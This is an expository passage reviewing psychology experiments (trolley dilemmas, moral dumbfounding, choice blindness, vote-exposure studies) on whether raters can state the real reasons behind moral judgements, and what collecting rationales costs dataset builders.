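Asking for a rater's reason assumes that the rater knows it. Psychologists have tested this assumption by asking people to judge several cases, inferring which principle they follow, and then asking them to explain their judgements. People who follow a principle they cannot put into words will leave it out of their explanations, however honest and careful they are.

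### Stories that differ in one feature

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three principles: that harm is worse when someone causes it by acting than by failing to act, worse as a means to a goal than as a foreseen side effect, and worse with physical contact than without it. Visitors to a website rated 32 short stories on a scale from 1 ("forbidden") through 4 ("permissible") to 7 ("obligatory"). In four of the stories, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people, and one man dies if they are saved.

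| Character | What he does | What saves the five |
|---|---|---|
| Evan | Pulls a lever that drops a man in front of the boxcar | The man's body slows the boxcar |
| Jeff | Leaves alone a lever that would stop the man from falling | The man's body slows the boxcar |
| Frank | Pushes the man off a footbridge | The man's body slows the boxcar |
| Dennis | Pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar to a side track and also drops a man in front of it | The boxcar has left the main track |

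Evan and Dennis both pull a lever without touching the man, and the numbers of dead and saved are the same. But Evan needs the man's body to slow the boxcar, whereas Dennis would save the five even if the man got out of the way. Participants rated Dennis's act 0.50 points more permissible on average. Since little else differs between the stories, the gap is evidence that people treat harm as worse when it is the means. Participants also rated Evan's act 0.70 points worse than Jeff's failure to act, and Frank's push 1.07 points worse than Evan's use of the lever. In all 18 such pairs, the average ratings of the 332 participants differed in the predicted direction, and the difference was statistically significant in 17.

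The researchers then showed each participant up to five pairs that the participant had rated in line with one of the principles. They placed the two stories side by side, reminded the participant which act he or she had judged more permissible, and asked why. A justification counted as sufficient if it identified a factual difference that could explain the two ratings. For Evan and Dennis, "Evan uses the man to stop the boxcar" would be sufficient, but "Killing is wrong" would not, because both kill someone.

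| Justification | Action or omission | Means or side effect | Contact or no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Offers a principle that does not fit the ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Expresses uncertainty about how to explain the ratings | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denies any moral difference between the stories | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Cites facts that are not in the story, or a mistaken answer | 10% | 29% | 32% |

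These are shares of 526 justifications rather than of participants, and one justification could count in several rows. A quarter of the participants had some formal education in moral philosophy, so the sample was probably better than most people at stating principles, but participants still gave a sufficient justification for fewer than a third of the means and side-effect pairs.

Participants gave sufficient justifications nearly twice as often for the contact pairs as for the means and side-effect pairs, and chance probably doesn't explain the gap. Individual ratings are partly random, so some of the participants who failed to give a sufficient justification may have had no principle to state. Someone who rated Evan a point below Dennis by chance, for example, would struggle to explain it. But this should have happened about as often with the contact pairs, because the average rating difference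 across the six pairs of each kind was almost the same (0.47 for contact, 0.46 for means and side-effect).

The 81% for action and omission is weaker evidence that people know their reasons. With the stories side by side, a participant can see that Evan pulls a lever and Jeff does not, and give this as the reason whether or not it influenced the ratings. Cushman and colleagues accept this and say their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at establishing it. They think something similar happened with contact. Participants often worked out that they had been harsher on the man who pushed, then rejected the distinction as morally irrelevant. One wrote that pulling a line had seemed more passive than pushing a man, "but that view is hard to justify now."

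The last row of the table covers explanations based on assumed facts. Some participants wrote, for instance, that the harm would not really happen, although the story said it would. If participants had made such assumptions while reading, these explanations should have been equally common whichever principle they were later asked about, especially as some stories appear in more than one kind of pair. But participants gave them for 9% of the means and contact pairs and 5% of the action pairs. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people invented some of these assumptions when they could not otherwise explain their ratings. Anna, in the messages example, may likewise have pictured a sixteen-year-old from the start or settled on an age while looking for something to write.

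### The principle of double effect

Philosophers call the distinction between Evan and Dennis the *principle of double effect*. It holds that harming someone for a greater good may be permissible if the harm is a foreseen side effect, but not if it is the means. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) tested it on about 5,000 visitors to the same website. The visitors came from 120 countries, but most were from English-speaking ones.

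In one pair of stories, Denise turns a runaway train away from five people and towards one, and Frank shoves a large man off a footbridge to stop the train. Among people who saw each story first, 89% judged Denise's act permissible and 11% judged Frank's permissible. The stories also differ in that Frank touches his victim and creates a new danger instead of redirecting an existing one. The second pair removes those differences. Ned and Oscar each throw a switch that sends the train onto a side track. Ned's track has a man on it whose body will slow the train, while Oscar's has a heavy object that will slow it, with a man standing in front. In this pair, 56% judged Ned's act permissible and 72% judged Oscar's permissible.

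The researchers asked 597 people who had accepted Denise's act and rejected Frank's to explain the difference. They set aside 267 answers that were blank or added facts to the story, such as that the five would hear the train and escape. They counted an answer as sufficient if it named any factual difference between the stories, but only 30% of the remaining 330 answers did, or about 17% of the original 597. The rate was 41% among people who had read moral philosophy and 27% among those who had not.

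Many of the failed explanations would look good in a dataset. A participant might defend Denise by saying that five lives outweigh one and condemn Frank by saying that killing is wrong. Each explanation supports its own verdict, but together they don't justify treating the cases differently, because Frank also saves five and Denise also kills. A researcher who collects one explanation per item and never compares a rater's explanations across items would not notice the problem.

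Hauser and colleagues had trouble finding people who judged Ned and Oscar differently. When both stories appeared in the same session, only 5.8% of participants did so, presumably because the wording was so similar that people repeated their first answer. The researchers therefore wrote to people who had seen only one of the stories, on average 20 weeks later, and asked about the other. Of the 207 who replied, 68 accepted Oscar's act and rejected Ned's. The researchers excluded any explanation that either coder considered blank or thought added facts to the story. Of the 23 that remained, three were sufficient. The sample is tiny, and some of the 68 may just have changed their minds over the 20 weeks, as people often do with such dilemmas.

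These figures also give a rough idea of how much an unstated principle can divide raters. 44% of people objected to Ned's act and 28% to Oscar's. If everyone who objects to Oscar would also object to Ned, then about 16% of people object to Ned only because he uses the man as a means. In a dataset that contained only Ned's story, more than a third of the "wrong" labels would come from a distinction that few of those raters could explain. Comparing groups of raters would probably not reveal it either, because people judged Oscar more leniently than Ned in every age, gender, religious and educational group large enough for a reliable test.

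### Keeping a verdict without a reason

In the trolley stories, people had difficulty explaining why two cases differ. In *moral dumbfounding*, people judge a single act to be wrong and keep that judgement even though they admit they cannot give a reason for it. The best-known example comes from *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000), a Lund University psychology report. Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister on holiday, decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An experimenter asked participants whether this was all right and argued against the reasons they gave. If someone mentioned the risk of a disabled child, for example, the experimenter could reply that the story ruled out pregnancy.

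According to Stanley and colleagues (2019), 80% of the participants at first said the act was not OK, and 68% still said so after the discussion. The 68% includes anyone who still believed they had a good reason, so it is not the share who were dumbfounded. Only 30 people took part, and the report never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

It nevertheless became important evidence for the *social intuitionist model*, which Haidt (2001) proposed in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail*. On this view, a moral judgement usually comes to mind suddenly, as a feeling that something is good or bad, without any awareness of weighing evidence. People reason afterwards, mainly to justify the verdict to others. If that is right, most of the reasons raters give for their labels are rationalisations.

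Those reasons would still be useful even if the model is right. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, separates the question of what information guides a judgement from whether intuition or deliberation produces it. Someone trying to explain why raters disagree mostly needs to know what information guided them. A rater who is instantly angry at a broken promise has not reasoned from a principle, but can still be right that the broken promise caused the anger.

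Cushman and colleagues make the related criticism that the Julie and Mark experiment asked people to justify a rule against incest, which is harder than stating the rule. The equivalent question in their own study would have been why harmful acts are worse than harmful omissions, and many people who gave sufficient justifications might not have been able to answer it. For a dataset, "because they're brother and sister" is a useful reason even if the rater cannot defend it. It identifies the feature of the story that would presumably have to change for the verdict to change.

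*The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) suggests another reason why people struggle to explain a moral judgement. During long fieldwork in Madagascar, the two anthropologists found that people there expect incest to bring calamity, such as failed crops and dead children. When asked why, people gave many answers, but none satisfied them or the anthropologists. Astuti and Bloch suggest that incest seems to undermine kinship as a whole, and with it the idea that any rule is binding, so no single harm could explain its seriousness. Their informants did not say this themselves, but if the interpretation is correct, a person can have a reason that is too broad for a one-line answer.

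### The dispute over Julie and Mark

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, objected that participants did have reasons, which the experimenters had wrongly dismissed. Participants might not have believed the story's claim that the siblings' relationship would survive unharmed. Or they might think that breaking an established moral norm for fun is wrong in itself, in which case "it's just wrong" is their reason rather than a failure to find one. On this account, participants who gave up the argument were being polite to the experimenter.

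To test this, the researchers asked participants whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences, and which of two statements about harmless norm-breaking they agreed with. They then stopped counting participants as dumbfounded if they doubted that the act was harmless or agreed that breaking a norm for fun is inherently wrong. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020) report in *Reasons or Rationalisations* that this left four of the 53 participants counted as dumbfounded. The researchers interviewed these four again and pointed out their inconsistencies, after which only one still counted. They reported that one in 53 was not significantly more than zero.

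That comparison is of little use, since one real case is enough to show that the phenomenon exists. McHugh and colleagues add that pointing out people's inconsistencies and inviting them to revise their answers is itself social pressure. Their main objection is that agreeing with a reason does not show that it produced the judgement. In their example, two friends decide against a swim because it is too much effort. One then remembers that a surfing competition will have made the beach crowded, and the other says, "Yeah exactly!", even though this further reason for staying away played no part in their decision.

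They therefore ran three online studies in which a reason had to pass more than one test to count. Participants read about Julie and Mark, explained their verdict in their own words, and read counterarguments. They then chose between "There is nothing wrong", "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason", and "It's wrong and I can provide a valid reason". The researchers classed those who chose the second answer as dumbfounded. In the first study, they credited participants with a reason only if the participants had both mentioned it unprompted and agreed with it when asked. In the other two, participants credited with the harm reason also had to apply it elsewhere, by condemning boxing, contact sports and risky activities in general.

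| Participants included | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| Only those who had not agreed with either reason | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Also those who agreed with a reason but had not mentioned it | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
| Also those who did not apply the harm reason consistently | – | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

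The strongest evidence against relying on agreement comes from participants who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour. In each study, more than half of them had agreed with at least one of the two reasons for condemning it (66 of 125 in the largest study). Since these participants didn't condemn the behaviour, their agreement with a reason doesn't show that they based their judgement on it.

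The test with boxing is less convincing. In Study 2, only one of 111 participants consistently applied, mentioned and agreed with the harm reason, but the test used a principle that hardly anybody believes, that any activity is wrong if it might hurt those who take part. A person can accept a broken nose in a boxing match and still think that a brother and sister should not risk their relationship, because the harms differ or because sport has benefits that outweigh its harms. McHugh and colleagues allow that people may hold narrower principles about particular kinds of harm.

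Their largest study also supports Royzman and colleagues more than the dispute suggests. The published counts imply that 90% of the dumbfounded participants had agreed with one of the two reasons, compared with 94% of participants who said they could give a reason and 53% of those who saw nothing wrong. Dumbfounded people apparently differ from people who approve of the act in the direction one would expect if thoughts of harm or broken norms influenced them. However, the same pattern would appear if people who had already condemned the siblings were more willing to accept any criticism of them.

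When dataset makers ask for reasons in a blank box, raters leave out considerations that they would recognise but do not think of. A list of reason categories lets raters select these considerations, but they also select others that they find reasonable but that did not influence the label.

### Other countries and less unusual stories

McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, repeated the task with more stories and with students in China, Indians mostly living in India, and a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. In *Heinz*, a man steals a drug to save his wife. In *Trolley*, someone pushes a person off a bridge to save five others. In *Cannibal*, a laboratory assistant eats meat from a body the laboratory was about to discard. In *Dog*, a family eats their pet after a car kills it. In *Promise*, a man promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave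 every week, but he doesn't.

The table shows the percentage of all participants who said the act was wrong but that they could not think of a reason. The figure in brackets shows these participants as a percentage of those who still called the act wrong, calculated from the published counts.

| Story | China (42 people) | India (181) | Mainly Middle East and North Africa (253) |
|---|---|---|---|
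| Heinz | 19% (29%) | 11% (15%) | 12% (20%) |
| Trolley | 21% (29%) | 26% (34%) | 19% (28%) |
| Julie and Mark | 17% (30%) | 18% (30%) | – |
| Cannibal | 31% (35%) | 24% (30%) | – |
| Dog | – | – | 16% (24%) |
| Promise | – | – | 9% (33%) |

Another 123 Chinese students read only the *Cannibal* story, and 38% of them were dumbfounded. Among people who judged four stories, 50% in China, 49% in India and 39% in the mixed group were dumbfounded at least once. McHugh and colleagues give a combined figure of 256 out of 513, but their samples add up to 599 people, so the share would be 43%. All the samples came through universities or consisted of graduates, and the Indian and mixed groups took the survey in English, so the samples do not represent their countries.

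*Promise* matters most for datasets because it is the closest to an ordinary item. It produced the lowest rate of dumbfounding, but mainly because most people saw nothing wrong. Of the 66 who condemned the son, 22 said they could not think of a reason, the highest proportion for any story in that group. The counterarguments may have persuaded these people that the obvious answer, "he promised", was not good enough.

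McHugh and colleagues explain dumbfounding as a result of learning. Someone who has often treated an act as wrong, and seen others do so, comes to classify it as wrong automatically. If nobody discusses why, the person learns the classification without a reason for it. This would explain why people struggle to give reasons for condemning taboo acts, which they rarely debate, and it implies that raters will have reasons ready for topics they have argued about.

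### What a "why" question can elicit

Trolley cases and taboo stories are poor guides to how often ordinary raters will fail to explain a label, because they were designed to remove the usual reasons, either by making two cases almost identical or by ruling out every obvious harm. The scenarios in ETHICS, by contrast, are deliberately uncontroversial. Dataset raters also don't have anyone arguing with them after they answer. Most participants in the dumbfounding studies wrote something when they first gave their verdict, and a dataset would have recorded only that first answer. Raters should therefore leave the reason blank less often than these experiments suggest, but a written reason shows only that the rater could think of something.

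A "why" question should work best for features that raters can see in the item and consider relevant, such as a lie, an injury or a broken promise. Even then, the answer may omit the feature that mattered. Participants often identified the difference between acting and failing to act when they saw two stories, but a rater who sees only Evan's story would probably write "he killed a man". That is true, but it doesn't show that the rater would be more lenient towards Jeff.

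Answers to the question will often leave out distinctions in how a harm comes about. The father in the original item reads his daughter's messages as a means of protecting her. Suppose a second father installs a program on his daughter's phone to block strangers, knowing that he will see some of her messages during setup. Reading them is a side effect. Some raters might condemn only the first father but give the reason "her messages are private", which is equally true in the second case. A list of categories would not help, because the ten principles that Machidon and colleagues offered their raters include none about means and side effects.

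Raters may also leave out considerations they would be embarrassed to defend. Participants who had judged physical contact more harshly often disowned the distinction once they noticed it. Someone who judges a father more severely than a mother for reading the same messages might also disown that distinction, citing privacy as the reason for judging the father and safety as the reason for judging the mother.

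When raters explain judgements about disgust and taboo, they are likely either to state the rule or to add a harm to support it. Researchers should not reject bare statements of the rule as low-quality answers, since they may be more accurate than the added harms. Asking about character could also help. Uhlmann and Zhu found that when someone did something offensive but harmless, people were less often at a loss to justify their judgement of the person's character than their judgement of the act. A rater who cannot say why eating the family dog is wrong may still be able to say what it suggests about the family. That answer explains a different judgement, though, and two raters who share a low opinion of the family could still disagree about whether eating the dog was wrong.

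The surest way to find a principle that raters cannot state is to compare labels on items that differ in one feature, as these experimenters did. The items should not appear close together. Only about one person in seventeen judged Ned and Oscar differently within a single session, compared with a third of those who judged the second story months later.

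## Experiments on whether stated reasons match the cause of a judgement

A rater who cannot state the principle behind a label will usually write some reason anyway. To check whether that reason led to the label, a researcher has to identify the cause without relying on the rater's explanation. Experimenters can do this by randomly varying a factor, measuring how much it changes people's judgements, and comparing the result with what people say influenced them.

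### Inferring a reason instead of observing it

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people cannot observe how they reach a judgement. People know their feelings and what they were paying attention to, but not the process that turned these into a judgement. When asked why they like someone, they think of what usually makes people likeable and name a cause that seems plausible. Their answer can still be right, because the plausible cause is often the real one.

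In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings, which were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

A study by Nisbett and Bellows is closer to a moral dataset, because participants judged a person from a written description, the file of a woman who had applied to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers independently varied five details: whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. The researchers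 found the actual effects by comparing participants who had received a detail with those who had not. Observers who never saw the file also guessed how such details would affect their ratings.

| Rating | Correlation between reported and actual effects | Correlation between participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
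| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants knew what had affected their ratings of her intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on common beliefs, for example that good grades are a sign of intelligence. They propose that a report should count as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

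Critics replied that the two psychologists had not defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. A reanalysis of the applicant study found clear evidence that participants did have access to their own mental processes. The published correlations are weak evidence that they lacked it, because each one compares averages for only five details. With so few, a result of 0.14 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.9.

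Averages also hide the differences between people that matter for explaining disagreement. Suppose the spilled coffee made Anna like the applicant less and Bilal like her equally more, and both said so. Their reports would be correct, but both the effect and the reported effect would average to zero. Each participant read only one version of the file, so the study could not measure how a detail affected any individual.

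*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stockings study misidentify what introspection should be expected to reveal. A shopper may, for example, have correctly reported what she liked about the stockings, while their position only settled which of four equally good pairs she picked. Nisbett and Wilson accept that participants may often have been right to name some other cause as more important. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Their experiments therefore don't show how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life. But if the order of the answers on a form decided some moral labels, even accurate remarks about the item would not explain why those labels differ.

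### Defending the opposite answer

Researchers can also test stated reasons by secretly changing a person's judgement and then asking the person to explain it. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then prominent in the Swedish media.

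A lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, revealing statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked the participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

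| Statements | Participants | Reversals noticed at once | Reversals that participants later said they had noticed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General principles | 81 | 33.8% | 10.6% | 44.4% |
| Current issues | 79 | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |

These percentages leave out neutral answers, which a reversal would not change, and cases where the trick failed. Hall and colleagues found no differences between individual statements and do not report separate rates. Their text gives the share of reversed principles noticed later as 8%, not 10.6%. 69% of participants missed at least one of the two reversals. Those who noticed generally assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

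Three people then read transcripts of the explanations, without knowing the original answers, and judged which position each speaker supported. Their estimates correlated at least as well with the reversed ratings (0.71) as with the ratings the trick had not altered (0.59). Fifty-three percent of participants gave at least one explanation unequivocally supporting the opposite of their original answer.

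These participants had said that surveillance should be forbidden, so their arguments for permitting it cannot be what led them to that answer. They were justifying an answer they mistakenly believed they had given. But if they hardly had an opinion to begin with, they had little to misreport.

Some of the evidence suggests weakly held attitudes. Participants noticed reversals more often when their original answer was nearer the end of the scale. Among the politically active, those who rated current issues were more likely to notice a reversal immediately than those who rated general principles. Hall and colleagues add that if moral judgements came from strong gut feelings, as Haidt's model implies, the reversed answers should have felt wrong.

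But weak attitudes probably don't explain everything. The answers whose reversal went unnoticed were fairly firm, averaging 2.8 or 7.2, so the reversal moved them by 4.4 points. Even when participants had marked a 1 or a 9, they missed 31.4% of the reversals. A dataset may therefore record a firm opinion where the rater doesn't hold one.

In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) reversed people's answers to political statements in Argentina just before the 2015 presidential election. In face-to-face interviews, 56 people noticed 40% of 131 reversals. Online, participants let 55% of 4,848 reversals stand, but they were less confident in these answers than in their real ones. Rieznik and colleagues take this as a sign that people had unconsciously detected the change. However, the software always showed reversed answers as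 mild ones, at 40 or 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and people may be less sure of mild answers.

The face-to-face interviews also show that a person can hold some opinions loosely and others firmly. The experimenters told participants that their answers, including the reversed ones, placed them closer to the candidate they opposed. None of those who had named a candidate changed their voting intention.

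A reason can even be sincere without being the cause of the label. In the messages example, Emil could sincerely defend a reversed label of "wrong" by citing the girl's privacy, which he does value. A good fit between a label and its explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation produced the label.

### Showing people how others voted

Neither experiment gives a good estimate of how many people leave the cause of a moral judgement out of their explanation, but the published figures from a larger experiment allow a rough one. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave 2,159 people two disputes each from MoralMoments, their collection of 135 disputes from the Reddit forum that supplied Scruples.

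Participants said whether the person who posted the story was at fault and how confident they were, on a four-point scale. The researchers had randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group saw what share of Reddit commenters agreed and disagreed with their verdict. A second group saw how certain the commenters on each side sounded, and a third saw both. A control group chose a topic label for the dispute instead. Everyone then answered again and could write why they had changed or kept their answer.

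Chen and colleagues count a judgement as weakened if the verdict changed or the confidence fell. By this measure, 5.3% of judgements weakened in the control group, 15.9% in the group that saw only the vote, 10.6% in the group that saw only the certainty, and 12.1% in the group that saw both. In the group that saw only the vote, 27.3% of judgements weakened when most commenters disagreed with the participant, and 7.9% when most agreed.

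Because chance decided who saw the vote, the control group shows roughly how many judgements would have weakened anyway. The share of weakening that the vote caused is therefore at least

$$\frac{15.9 - 5.3}{15.9} \approx 0.67$$

apart from sampling error. The true share could be higher, because seeing the vote may also have reassured some people who would otherwise have wavered.

Only 32% of the explanations in this group mentioned the vote, but most of the explanations came from people whose judgement had not changed. The proper comparison with the two thirds uses only the 112 explanations for weakened judgements. The detailed results imply that about 54 of these (48%) mentioned the vote. One participant, for example, wrote that the nearly even split left them "a little uncertain either way".

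The control group was almost exactly the same size and produced 36 explanations for weakened judgements, so the vote accounts for at least about 76 of the 112. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar comparison in another of their experiments. Students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. For each of eight such words, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced:

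$$\text{awareness ratio} = \frac{\text{people who report the influence}}{\text{people whom it influenced}}$$

The same ratio can be calculated from the MoralMoments results, both for weakened judgements and for those that grew more confident.

| | Weakened | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations in the group that saw the vote | 112 | 85 |
| Explanations in the control group | 36 | 25 |
| Difference, which the vote caused | 76 | 60 |
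| Explanations that mentioned the vote | 54 | 40 |
| Awareness ratio | 0.71 | 0.67 |

On these figures, about seven in ten of the people whom the vote influenced said so. By contrast, the ratios for the eight words ranged from 0 to 2.44, so for some words many more students reported being influenced than probably were.

The estimate of three in ten is uncertain. Among the explanations for weakened judgements, 58 did not mention the vote, 22 more than in the control group. Given sampling error alone, the true difference could be anywhere from about 3 to 41, so between 5% and 43% of the people influenced could have left the vote out. The similar result for strengthened judgements makes the lowest values less likely. The ratio also depends on every mention being correct. If some of the 54 people who mentioned the vote would have wavered without seeing it, more people changed their judgement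 because of the vote without saying so. Chen and colleagues separately counted the explanations in which the crowd's opinion had influenced the participant. These made up 38% of the 112, which would lower the ratio to about 0.57.

Even a high ratio would not show that people had observed the influence rather than inferred it. Participants saw the vote as a picture of 100 coloured figures just before they answered again, so it was noticeable and a plausible reason to reconsider. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to infer the right cause under these conditions. An outsider might have guessed it too, but the experiment had no observers for comparison. Raters would probably report less obvious influences, such as the story they had read just before, less often.

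The vote also affected the reasons given by people whose judgement stayed the same. In the control group, 43% of their explanations appealed to fairness, rights or responsibility, and 45% to circumstances such as how someone had behaved or communicated. Among those who saw the vote, the figures were 36% and 33%. Some wrote about the vote instead, which is natural because they were explaining why they had kept their answer. But two raters with the same judgement could also give different reasons because of what each had just seen.

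Chen and colleagues treat the explanations as exploratory evidence. People wrote them afterwards, and writing them was optional, so 64% of judgements had one. The explanations also could not distinguish conformity from other processes, such as paying attention only to certain information.

The researchers add that people who changed their judgement after seeing social information were more likely to do so without explaining it. Their figures don't support this, because they show unexplained changes as a share of all judgements, which rises whenever more people change. Among weakened judgements, explanations were about equally common in the group that saw the vote (66%) and the control group (63%). The missing explanations could still have differed in content.

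Coding errors probably matter little. A language model identified the mentions of the vote, and Chen and colleagues checked it against an expert. The model found 87% of the expert's mentions, and 91% of the mentions it reported were correct, so the missed and false mentions nearly cancel out in the total.

### Adding random checks to a dataset

Raters who choose different labels usually differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show whether a stated reason caused the label. If an experimenter randomly chooses which raters receive a piece of information, the raters' outlook and first reaction cannot affect who receives it.

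Dataset makers could do the same with the facts of an item. Suppose 100 raters read that the daughter in the messages example is sixteen and another 100 read that she is nine. If 70 of the first group but only 30 of the second answer "wrong", then at least 40 of those 70 gave their label because of her age, leaving aside sampling error. If only 15 of the 70 mention her age, at least 25 left out the fact that decided their answer.

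This check gives only a total and doesn't identify the 25. To test individual explanations, researchers could show the same raters the other version some weeks later. If reasons are informative, raters who cited the girl's age should change their label more often than raters who did not. Some raters should see the original version again, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that people often switch sides even when the item stays the same.

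Researchers could also ask outsiders, who know only the item and each rater's label, to guess which raters will switch. The raters' explanations contain information about the individual beyond the label and common sense only if they predict the switches better than these guesses do. The applicant study used averages, so this comparison was not possible.

Dataset makers could also show raters a few of their own labels reversed, as Hall and colleagues did, to see how firmly they hold the original judgements. They would have to tell raters about the deception afterwards, so the check would probably work only once per rater. It would also be a poor way to screen out careless raters, since more than two thirds of the participants in the park missed at least one reversal.

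Random changes are most useful for influences that raters would deny or be embarrassed to admit. If half the raters read about a father and half about a mother, a difference in labels would reveal a double standard, whatever reasons the raters gave. But researchers can randomly vary only what they show raters, not the raters' upbringing or principles, so they might learn that the girl's age changed Anna's verdict without learning why Anna thinks that age matters.

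## What it costs to collect reasons, and how asking changes the answers

Raters need more time per item when they must also give a reason, so a fixed budget covers fewer items. Estimates of the extra time differ. Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022) found in *Explaining Why* that labels with reasons took about 2.5 times as long as labels alone. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) collected over 10,000 judgements in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* and found that giving reasons took experienced workers almost no extra time.

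### Why the two measurements differ

Sullivan and colleagues asked 332 people to classify the same ten film reviews as positive or negative. Most participants chose a label and then, on the next screen, highlighted the words and phrases that supported it. One group gave labels only. Kutlu and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers judge how relevant a web page was to a search topic, such as how to adopt a dog. Some also copied two or three sentences from the page to support their answer. Workers who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without.

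The tasks explain part of the difference. Someone who decides that a page offers dogs for adoption has usually just read the passage that shows it, and only has to copy it. But the evidence for a film review's verdict is scattered through the text. In the group that supplied the 2.5 figure, the median participant highlighted 14.2% of the words, or about 32 words per review.

Practice probably explains some of the rest. The film study ended after ten reviews. The experienced workers in the relevance study were slow at first in both versions of the task, and they took longer to speed up when they had to supply an excerpt. But practice is unlikely to be the full explanation. In the study by Zaidan and colleagues that introduced highlights, trained raters took about twice as long when they also highlighted, as Kutlu and colleagues note. *ER-Test* (2022) timed 178 Mechanical Turk workers on short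 film reviews. A label took 141 seconds, and a label with highlights took 263 seconds, 1.9 times as long. Workers who were given the label and only had to highlight took 110 seconds, so doing both tasks together saved no time.

The relevance result also depends on which workers stayed. The 8% of workers who completed 20 tasks made about half of the judgements. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that because both versions paid five cents, anyone who found copying excerpts slow had a reason to leave or hurry. The two extra seconds are therefore a good estimate for practised people who find copying easy, but probably too low for everyone else.

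None of these studies timed free-text explanations, which moral items often need. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, timed a task closer to a moral one. They asked 104 people to rate how harmful short posts about immigration, religion or gender were, and to write at least 50 words about each rating. The two groups of raters averaged 198 and 210 seconds per post. At the study's hourly rates, each judgement cost about one Canadian dollar.

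Every rater had to write, so the study doesn't show how long the ratings alone would have taken, but its figures allow a rough estimate of the minimum extra time. The slower group wrote about 63 words per post, which would take around 94 seconds at an assumed typing speed of 40 words a minute. That leaves 116 seconds for everything else, so the rationale multiplied the time by at least 1.8, not counting time spent deciding what to write. Shorter explanations are not necessarily much quicker. The raters in VariErr needed about three minutes per item, although they wrote only one sentence for each label.

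### Fewer raters for the same money

If a share *q* of people hold some view, the chance that at least one of *n* raters holds it is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If 20% of people hold a view, five raters have a 67% chance of including at least one person who holds it. When collecting reasons makes each rater cost 2.5 times as much, the same money pays for two raters, and the chance falls to 36%. The table repeats this calculation for the other measurements. Where the number of raters is not whole, some items get one more rater than others.

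| What raters supply | Time, where a label alone is 1 | Raters for the cost of five labels | Chance that at least one holds the view | Chance that at least two do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 5 | 67% | 26% |
| Copied excerpt, experienced workers (Kutlu and colleagues) | 1.07 | 4.7 | 64% | 23% |
| Highlights, short reviews (*ER-Test*) | 1.9 | 2.7 | 45% | 8% |
| Highlights, full reviews (Sullivan and colleagues) | 2.5 | 2 | 36% | 4% |
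| Highlights for both labels (Sullivan and colleagues) | 3.8 | 1.3 | 25% | 1% |

The last column matters because a single unusual label may be a mistake. Two raters who independently give the same unusual label for compatible reasons are much better evidence of a real minority view, but a project with only two raters per item will almost never find such a pair.

Two raters who give reasons can still be more informative than five who give only labels when an item divides people evenly. Two raters picked at random from the five in the messages example would disagree six times out of ten. If they were Anna and Dina, their explanations would reveal the problem with the girl's age, which the five labels would not. Using fewer raters loses the most information about rare views.

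A project can avoid much of the loss by collecting labels first and reasons only where they are needed. Suppose 100 items get five labels each, which costs 500 units, and raters disagree on 20 of them. Asking five new raters to label and explain those 20 items costs another 250 units at the 2.5 rate, for a total of 750. Collecting five explained labels on every item would cost 1,250. The project would also need reasons for some items on which raters agreed, to tell whether reasons differ more where labels differ. Ten such items would add 125 units. If the dispute is likely to be over a quantity, such as the daughter's age, asking for a range of numbers may be enough.

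### How the form changes the reason

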